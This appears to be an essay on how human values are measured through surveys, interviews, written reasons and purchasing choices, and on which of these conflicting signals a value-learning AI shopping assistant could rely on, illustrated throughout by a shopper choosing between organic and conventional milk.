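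Even when values and behaviour match, the behaviour may have shaped the reported values rather than the reverse. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people partly infer their attitudes from what they do, and Fischer applies this to values. If Ruth notices that she has bought organic milk for years, she may conclude that she cares about nature and say so on the PVQ. Her purchases would then agree with her survey answers but would not be an independent check on them.

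There is some evidence that behaviour can change values. In an experiment by Mogan-Naidu with 40 participants, those who had done a breathing exercise together gave more importance to conservation values and less to self-direction than those who had solved puzzles. Fischer and Roepstorff questioned 137 people over 11 days at a religious festival in southeast Asia and found a gradual shift from self-centred values towards concern for others. The experiment was small, and a festival surrounds people with religious ideas as well as making them act in certain ways. Fischer says this research needs systematic replication.

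### Averaging over many choices

The usual reply to these objections is that they apply only to single choices. Ruth might buy conventional milk once because she is short of cash or in a hurry, but over a year of shopping, travelling, voting and giving to charity, such accidents should cancel out and the overall pattern should reflect her values.

This reply is correct for influences that vary from one choice to the next. Suppose each choice correlates with a value at ρ, and any two choices correlate with each other at c. The average of k choices then correlates with the value at:

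ρ√k ÷ √(1 + (k − 1)c)

If a single choice has a correlation of 0.2 with the value, and the value is the only thing that the choices have in common, c is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If the choices also have something else in common, such as a tight budget, c will be higher. The table compares this case with one in which c is 0.2:

| Number of choices | Only the value in common (c = 0.04) | Budget also in common (c = 0.2) |
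|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Fifty choices are very informative in the first case, but in the second they are barely more informative than ten, because the student's budget is equally tight on every shopping trip. Norms have the same effect if people expect Ruth to behave in a certain way wherever she goes. Because of habit, a year of weekly milk purchases may reflect a single decision. Kalimeri and colleagues' accuracy also levelled off as they added more websites. We would expect this if people's online activities share influences other than their values, but website names may also contain too little information.

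Observing a person in different settings is therefore more useful than observing them more often in one. Ruth's budget limits what she spends on food but not how she votes, and her colleagues' expectations have less effect on what she does at home. Roccas and Sagiv report that benevolence has predicted acts as different as volunteering to help an experimenter, keeping promises and choosing a career. If Ruth's behaviour pointed to benevolence in all these settings, it would be hard to attribute the pattern to her income or to any one group's norms.

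Everyday purchases may also be among the choices that reveal least about people's values. Fischer cites a 2009 study by Eyal and others in which values were more relevant to people's intentions for distant situations than for near ones. When Ruth imagines next year, she can think about what matters to her, but at the shelf she has to consider the price and a child who wants to go home. The study measured intentions, which people often fail to carry out, so it doesn't show that distant plans are better evidence of values.

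A long record creates another problem, because values can change while the researcher is collecting it. Roccas and Sagiv cite a study in which people's scores on the same values correlated at 0.67 to 0.94 after one month but only 0.50 to 0.66 after two years. Some of the drop may reflect real change. A researcher who averages five years of Ruth's receipts may be including priorities she no longer has.

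Averaging doesn't help with weakness of will either, if the lapses are regular. A thousand packets of cigarettes are no better evidence than ten that the smoker doesn't care about his health. A researcher who looks at a wider range of his behaviour might find that he has also paid for nicotine patches and a course on giving up. His purchases then conflict, and the researcher will have to ask him which of them he stands by.

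## Which signal a system that learns human values should rely on

Suppose Ruth lets an AI assistant order her groceries. It has her PVQ answers, a transcript of the interview about milk and two years of receipts, and the three conflict. She scored high on nature in the survey, talked only about her children in the interview, and has bought conventional milk since the price rise. The assistant is a value learner, a system that estimates what people value from what they say or do and acts on the estimate. A researcher can simply report the conflict, but the assistant has to choose which milk to order.

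### The case for combining every measure

An engineer might treat the three sources like three thermometers in the same room. The reasoning would be:

- Ruth has a stable order of values.
- Her interview, survey answers and choices each reflect that order, with some error.
- The errors are largely independent of one another.
- Therefore the assistant should combine all three sources and give more weight to the more accurate ones.

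If the premises are true, the standard statistical method is to weight each source in proportion to 1 ÷ its error variance, which is the average squared distance between its readings and the truth. Suppose the assistant is estimating how much more Ruth cares about health than about nature, and the error variance is 1 for the survey, 1 for the interview and 2 for her choices. The weights are then 40%, 40% and 20%. Including her choices lowers the error variance of the combined estimate from 0.5 to 0.4, even though they are the least accurate source, and nobody has to decide which method is the right one.

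### Whether there is a stable order to find

Baruch Fischhoff questioned the first premise in his 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* He contrasted two assumptions that researchers make. One is that people already have an answer to any question about their values, so the researcher only needs to ask clearly. The other is that people have a few basic values and work out more specific ones when asked. On the second assumption, Ruth may have a settled concern for her children but not form a view on how their health compares with the survival of skylarks until an interviewer asks or she sees a price label.

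*Measuring Labile Values*, a review of research on poorly formed preferences, concludes that the way of asking may be a major factor in shaping the values of people who don't hold clear ones. The person asking can introduce random errors, systematic errors or overly extreme judgements. The wine-cooler drinkers who said they had never thought about the matter before were probably open to this kind of influence.

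If Ruth forms her preferences this way, the comparison with thermometers fails. When two thermometers in a room disagree, at least one is wrong. But Ruth's interview and her receipts could both be accurate records of preferences she formed on different days, and averaging them might not describe her preferences on either day.

Some pairs of values may have no order at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without considering them equally good. If they were exactly equal, a small bonus such as a free flight would settle the choice, but it probably wouldn't. The paper cites experiments in which people did have gaps like this in their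 preferences, which a ranking task would hide.

People also disagree about what their values are like. For *How do people interpret the value concept?*, Seewann and Verwiebe (2020) held focus groups with 38 people and then surveyed 1,519 Austrians, who placed themselves on a six-step scale between pairs of opposing statements. Fifty-six per cent leaned towards saying that their values had changed greatly during their lives, and the other 44% that the same values had always applied. Thirty-four per cent leaned towards calling their values contradictory and hard to put into practice, and 26% towards finding them difficult to describe. One man in the focus groups had been asked to take part in corruption at work, which set his loyalty to his colleagues against his honesty.

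These answers suggest that "What are your values?" means different things to different people. One person may list lifelong principles, and another may list what her divorce has recently taught her. This doesn't prove that a third of Austrians lack an order of values, because someone can have clear priorities and still find them painful to follow. The answers also weren't very stable. When 935 of the respondents answered again a year later, their old and new answers correlated at only 0.42 to 0.47, though each correlation was based on a single question.

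The premise is more plausible for broad priorities. The retest figures that Roccas and Sagiv cite show that people's value scores are fairly stable over a month, which would be hard to explain if they invented their answers each time. Ratings and rankings also tend to agree about the top and bottom of a person's list. An assistant could therefore record that Ruth puts health and nature well above excitement, and leave the order of those two open until she has to choose between them.

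### Errors that interviews and surveys share

Ruth describes herself in both the interview and the survey. If she thinks of herself as a mother who looks after her children properly, she will probably say so to an interviewer and tick the matching portraits on the PVQ, whether or not she lives that way. Her answers can be wrong even if she isn't trying to impress anyone, because people can sincerely misjudge themselves. If she has misjudged herself, the interview and the survey will err in the same direction, so combining them won't remove the error.

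The loss of accuracy can be large. If the survey and interview errors in the earlier example correlate at 0.8, weights of 40%, 40% and 20% give an error variance of about 0.66. The assistant would still calculate 0.4, so it would act on its estimate with too much confidence.

Shared errors also distort the weights. Nobody can look up Ruth's true values, so an engineer has to judge each source by how well it agrees with the others. With three sources and independent errors, there is a formula for this. The survey's accuracy, meaning the correlation between survey scores and people's true values, is:

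accuracy of survey = √(r(survey, interview) × r(survey, choices) ÷ r(interview, choices))

Suppose that, across a large group of shoppers, survey and interview scores for a value correlate at 0.5 with each other and at 0.2 with choices. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.71 for both the survey and the interview, and 0.28 for choices. Now suppose that people's self-image accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 correlation between survey and interview. Without it, all three correlations would be 0.2, and each source would have an accuracy of 0.45. The engineer would therefore conclude that surveys and interviews are much better evidence than choices, even though all three are equally good.

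Giving each source a single weight is also too simple, because a source can measure one value well and another badly. Ponizovskiy and colleagues found that essays and the SVS agreed moderately about tradition and not at all about power. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that neutral, direct questions are poorly suited to measuring ethical values about the environment, and recommends indirect methods such as stories. If she is right, a survey could measure Ruth's wish for a comfortable life quite well and still miss much of what Ruth feels about the countryside.

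Interviews and surveys are still worth combining, but the engineer should count their agreement as less than two independent pieces of evidence. A report from Ruth's sister would add more, especially if she based it on what she had seen rather than what Ruth had told her.

### Choices as the standard

Another option is to ignore what Ruth says and rely on her purchases. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) criticizes this approach but describes its strengths fairly. Choices are detailed and reflect each person's circumstances. They show which priorities people keep when they face real trade-offs, and they combine morality, prudence and whim in one decision. People can make choices without being introspective or eloquent, and those choices leave records that others can check. Relying on choices also protects people from having others decide how they should live, as would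 happen if the assistant overruled Ruth's purchases in the name of her "real" values.

Income, habit and social norms weaken the inference from choices to values, as the evidence on behaviour has shown. An AI system faces a further problem, because it has to assume something about how people choose before it can infer anything from their choices. Many systems assume that people usually pick what they prefer but sometimes make mistakes. For two milks, the usual formula is:

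P(organic) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is how much more Ruth likes organic milk than conventional milk, and β is how consistently she acts on her preferences. If she buys organic milk 73% of the time, β × d must be 1. She could have a moderate preference and moderate consistency (d = 1, β = 1), or a stronger preference and less consistency (d = 2, β = 0.5). The formula also allows d = −1 and β = −1, which would mean that Ruth prefers conventional milk but tends to choose the milk she likes less.

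More receipts can't rule out this last explanation, even though nobody would believe it. A general rule of favouring simpler explanations can't either, according to a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite. The engineer therefore needs an assumption about human beings, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. A system built on this assumption would give more weight to the afternoon when Ruth compared every label on the shelf than to the forty shopping trips on which she repeated her decision.

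A system that solved this problem would still only have explained Ruth's behaviour, and predicting what people do is different from knowing what to do for them. A supermarket deciding how many cartons to stock should use whatever predicts sales best. But an assistant that shops for the smoker may predict with 95% accuracy that he will buy cigarettes on Friday, and it still should not order them if he has asked it to help him stop.

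An assistant also changes the behaviour it learns from. If it orders the cigarettes because he bought them last week, the next receipt records the assistant's decision as well as his own. After a year, the data will appear to show a very consistent preference for smoking, even if he never chose to buy another packet. Prediction is therefore an especially poor test for a system that makes the purchases it predicts.

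### Values as what people attend to

Edelman proposes keeping choices as evidence but asking how they came about. People decide what to look for before they choose between the options they find. In his example, he makes a witty remark to his colleagues instead of staying silent. He had earlier decided to look for witty things to say, and he thinks that decision, which he calls an attentional policy, reveals more about him than the remark does. Ruth's attentional policy might be to check the ingredients of anything her children eat.

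Edelman counts these policies as values only when they are constitutive, meaning that following them is part of the life the person wants to live. For example, someone who decides to be more honest with friends may come to see honesty as part of what a good friendship is. A driver's policy of watching the road is instrumental, because the driver follows it to avoid a crash and would be glad to let a machine do it.

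He suggests questions an interviewer could use to tell them apart. Does the person give a few reasons that all point to one result, or many loosely connected reasons? Would she be happy to stop if she were going to get the result anyway? Would she hand the task to a clone of herself? Does she keep checking whether it is working while she does it?

These questions could clarify the answer at the top of Ruth's ladder, "It's my job to see that they eat well." The interviewer could ask her to imagine that a doctor had guaranteed the children's health whatever they ate. If Ruth would happily stop reading labels, she reads them only to keep the children healthy. If she would still want to choose their food herself, then feeding them well is part of being the mother she wants to be. A standard laddering interview might not reveal the difference, because the interviewer keeps asking what each thing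 is for and may miss that Ruth also values the activity itself.

Edelman proposes that recommendation systems and welfare calculations should count only "meaningful" choices, those that express a person's values. In his example, Janet takes a soul-crushing job because she needs to feed her children, and she says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. Edelman would ask which options she had considered. If she had been looking for ways to take responsibility, he would expect her to have considered a wide range of options. If she had just looked for any job that paid, he would treat her choice as a sign of a tough situation, not an expression of her values. This rule is meant to stop companies from benefiting when they leave people with no alternative.

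The example also shows a weakness in the proposal. Janet may have searched so narrowly because her children matter more to her than anything else, in which case the choice clearly expresses her values. People with little money often have few options, so a system that ignored constrained choices would also have less evidence about what poor people value. Edelman partly answers this by suggesting that such a choice is an opportunity to ask whether the person wishes her situation had been different. Her answer could then count as evidence even if the choice didn't.

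The proposal has little evidence so far. Edelman says that his tests almost always give the same result, but he reports no data. He concedes that people need more introspection and eloquence to report their values than to make choices, and that their reports are harder to verify. His idea is still useful to someone designing a shopping assistant, because it suggests recording which labels Ruth reads and which products she compares, as well as what she buys.

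### Preferences as evidence about values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the goal of an AI system, whether the system learns them from choices or statements. A preference for organic over conventional milk only ranks two options. Without the reason for that ranking, a system can't tell how Ruth would judge a new product such as oat milk.

They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately on each relevant value. She then weighs the evaluations against one another, as far as she can, in a way that depends on the situation. Finally, she acts on the result. For example, Ruth might rank organic milk first on health and nature and last on cost. Health outweighs cost for her in an ordinary week, but not in a week when the car needs repairs. Her preference changes because she weighs the same values differently.

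This model helps explain why the measures disagree. Ruth's receipts record only the result of the weighing. Her ladder records one or two of the evaluations, and her PVQ scores describe how she weighs values in general. An assistant that knew all three would have information about different stages of her decision, and it would lose that information by averaging them.

The objection matters less for groceries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people usually know how to trade quality against cost when buying groceries, so a system can reasonably learn a single score for each product. They consider this approach inadequate for an assistant that helps someone in many areas of life over many years. Scores learned from Ruth's grocery shopping won't show whether she should move her children to another school, and her values may have changed by the time she has to decide.

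A common remedy is to satisfy the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. If organic milk turned out to be no healthier, the assistant could infer that Ruth would stop paying extra for it. This works when people change their minds because they learned something. It doesn't help when their values themselves change, or when their preferences have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment.

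Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think a general assistant should aim to meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected have agreed on. A good assistant stays aware of how little it may know about someone's values. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them and lets her decide. It also respects other people and refuses to help harm them. On this view, the assistant uses a person's preferences as evidence rather than trying to maximize them.

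The proposal has clear advantages in cases like the smoker's, where his purchases conflict with his stated aims. But agreeing on the standards could be at least as hard as measuring values. The proposal also doesn't solve the measurement problem. Ruth's assistant could be modest and respectful and still not know which milk to order, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant must still learn the preferences of each person it helps.

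### Choices and written reasons in an energy survey

If a person's choices and reasons conflict, a system needs a rule for deciding between them. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) tests several rules on a consultation about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving matters to the market, and 876 of them also wrote a reason for at least one of their choices. Annotators had marked which values each reason mentioned, and the study used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

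One method used only the points. It started from a table showing which values each policy served, then gave each value all the points that a person had awarded to those policies. A participant who gave 10 points to municipal leadership, 20 to residents acting for themselves, 30 to the market, 20 to large-scale generation in a few places and 20 to becoming a major energy supplier would score as follows:

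| Value | Policies it supports, by points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 + 20 | 100 |
| Cooperation | 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 | 80 |
| Nature and landscape | 10 + 20 + 20 + 20 | 70 |
| Leadership | 10 + 20 + 30 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 10 + 20 | 30 |

Another method ignored the points and counted how often each value appeared in the person's reasons. Liscio and colleagues also combined the points and the reasons, and gave priority to the reasons when the two conflicted. If someone's reason for a policy mentioned cooperation but not cost-effectiveness, and cost-effectiveness ranked higher by points, the software deleted the link between cost-effectiveness and that policy for that person. The rule is based on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as relevant when they deliberate. If they chose by deliberating about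 their values, those values should appear in their reasons.

Two evaluators then read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. When the evaluators agreed, the combined method matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method that used only points. A method that used only reasons did almost as well.

This is weaker support for written reasons than it seems, because the method that used only points was easy to beat. It used the same table for everyone, and that table linked cost-effectiveness to all six policies, so cost-effectiveness came first, or tied for first, however a person divided the points. The evaluators had also read the reasons, where people state their values much more openly than they do by dividing points. Judging the values was difficult even for people who knew the consultation well. The evaluators agreed on only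 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made (45%, kappa = 0.25).

The participants never said whether the results were right, so Liscio and colleagues' study measured how well software reproduces an outsider's reading of a person's values. The rule for conflicts also treats a value that someone doesn't mention as irrelevant to the choice, but Bond and colleagues found that people often fail to name things that matter to them. If Ruth wrote only "for the children's health" beside organic milk, the software could remove nature from her reasons for buying it.

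Liscio and colleagues suggest asking people about such conflicts, and they tested a way of deciding whom to ask first. Their software picked the participants whose points and reasons disagreed most, then learned from annotators' labels for those people's reasons as if the participants had supplied the labels themselves. It learned no faster than when it picked people at random, probably in part because it mostly picked people who had written very little. Their reasons gave little information about which values mattered more to them, and this produced the mismatch with their points. An assistant should therefore check that Ruth has said enough about her reasons before it treats a mismatch with her receipts as a conflict.

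### Questionnaires, preferred answers and stated priorities

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of evidence from the same people. Over 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in the 21-portrait PVQ. They then chose realistic questions on topics such as family, work and law, ranked the values that mattered for answering each one, and wrote an answer guided by that ranking. The resulting dataset, Re³Culture, is meant to help AI developers adapt language models to different cultures.

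The questionnaire predicted people's priorities on particular questions poorly. Yao and colleagues took pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently for a question and checked whether her PVQ scores put them in the same order. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The PVQ scores of people with very different profiles matched less often, so a person's own scores contained a little information about her priorities.

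Heath's participants seemed more consistent, since those who rated a value highly on the SVS also tended to rate it highly in a local dispute. But Heath compared different people's ratings of the same two values. Yao and colleagues' test was harder because it compared each person's values with one another, and included only values that the person already considered relevant to the question. They also used a language model to sort the values people named into Schwartz's ten categories, and any mistakes it made would have pushed the result towards 50%.

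Some of the mismatch reflects real differences in how people weigh values across topics. On questions about law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 and 0.153 on Yao and colleagues' scale). On questions about personal life choices, they gave self-direction much more weight than conformity (0.361 and 0.115). A single ranking of the two values therefore could not fit both topics, even if a questionnaire measured it accurately.

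Developers often train language models on a different signal, people's choices between two answers to the same question. Yao and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for these choices in PRISM, an existing collection of conversations between people and language models. They used only conversations about values or controversial subjects. Agreement with the person's values came up in 11.4% of the explanations, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual accuracy. People didn't mention values much more often when the two answers expressed very different values. The share was 5.7% for the quarter of pairs with the most similar values, 15.5% and 13.9% for the middle quarters, and 10.4% for the quarter with the most different values.

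People may not recognise all their reasons, though. Someone may call an answer helpful partly because it agrees with her, so 11.4% probably underestimates how often values affected the choice. The result still shows that preferring an answer is ambiguous evidence of a person's values. If Ruth prefers one of two replies about organic farming, she may share its concern for wildlife or just find it easier to read.

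Yao and colleagues favour asking people to state their priorities directly. A language model judged that 95.3% of participants' answers fitted the values they had ranked. When the researchers swapped each person's top two values, the figure fell to 84.5%. But the researchers had told participants to follow their rankings when writing their answers, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. Most answers also fitted the swapped order, which suggests that an answer alone often doesn't reveal which value the person ranked higher.

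These results show how the signals relate to one another, but not which one would best help a model predict what an individual will do or approve of. They do suggest that a system could misjudge a person's values if it fills gaps in its knowledge of them with general assumptions. Participants reported both their own values and what they thought their community expected. For nearly all the cultures, language models simulating community members produced values closer to these perceived expectations than to participants' own reported values. An assistant that knew only Ruth's age and country might therefore attribute to her the values that people assume mothers like her have.

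### Interviews as input for simulated people

Detailed interviews are one way to avoid such assumptions. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer General Social Survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80 of her 100 answers, the model would match about 68 of the 100.

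Measuring the model against people's own consistency is fair, because no method can be expected to predict answers that people change at random. The study also showed that interviews contain a lot of information about a person that age, sex and other background details don't. But the interviews covered people's lives in general and did not use laddering to link products to values, and the General Social Survey covers many things besides values.

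A fair test of whether interviews are better input than surveys would have to give both to the same people and take the same amount of their time for each. The nearest comparison among the studies of values is a small study by Yun and colleagues, in which a language model represented people about equally well from their chats and from their PVQ scores. A model that has seen a person's survey answers has an advantage in predicting their other survey answers, since people tend to use the rating scale in the same way each time. Predicting choices people make some months later would favour neither input.

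A model could predict Ruth's survey answers perfectly without identifying her values. If she had reported her habits instead of her goals on the PVQ, perfect predictions of her answers would also reflect her habits.
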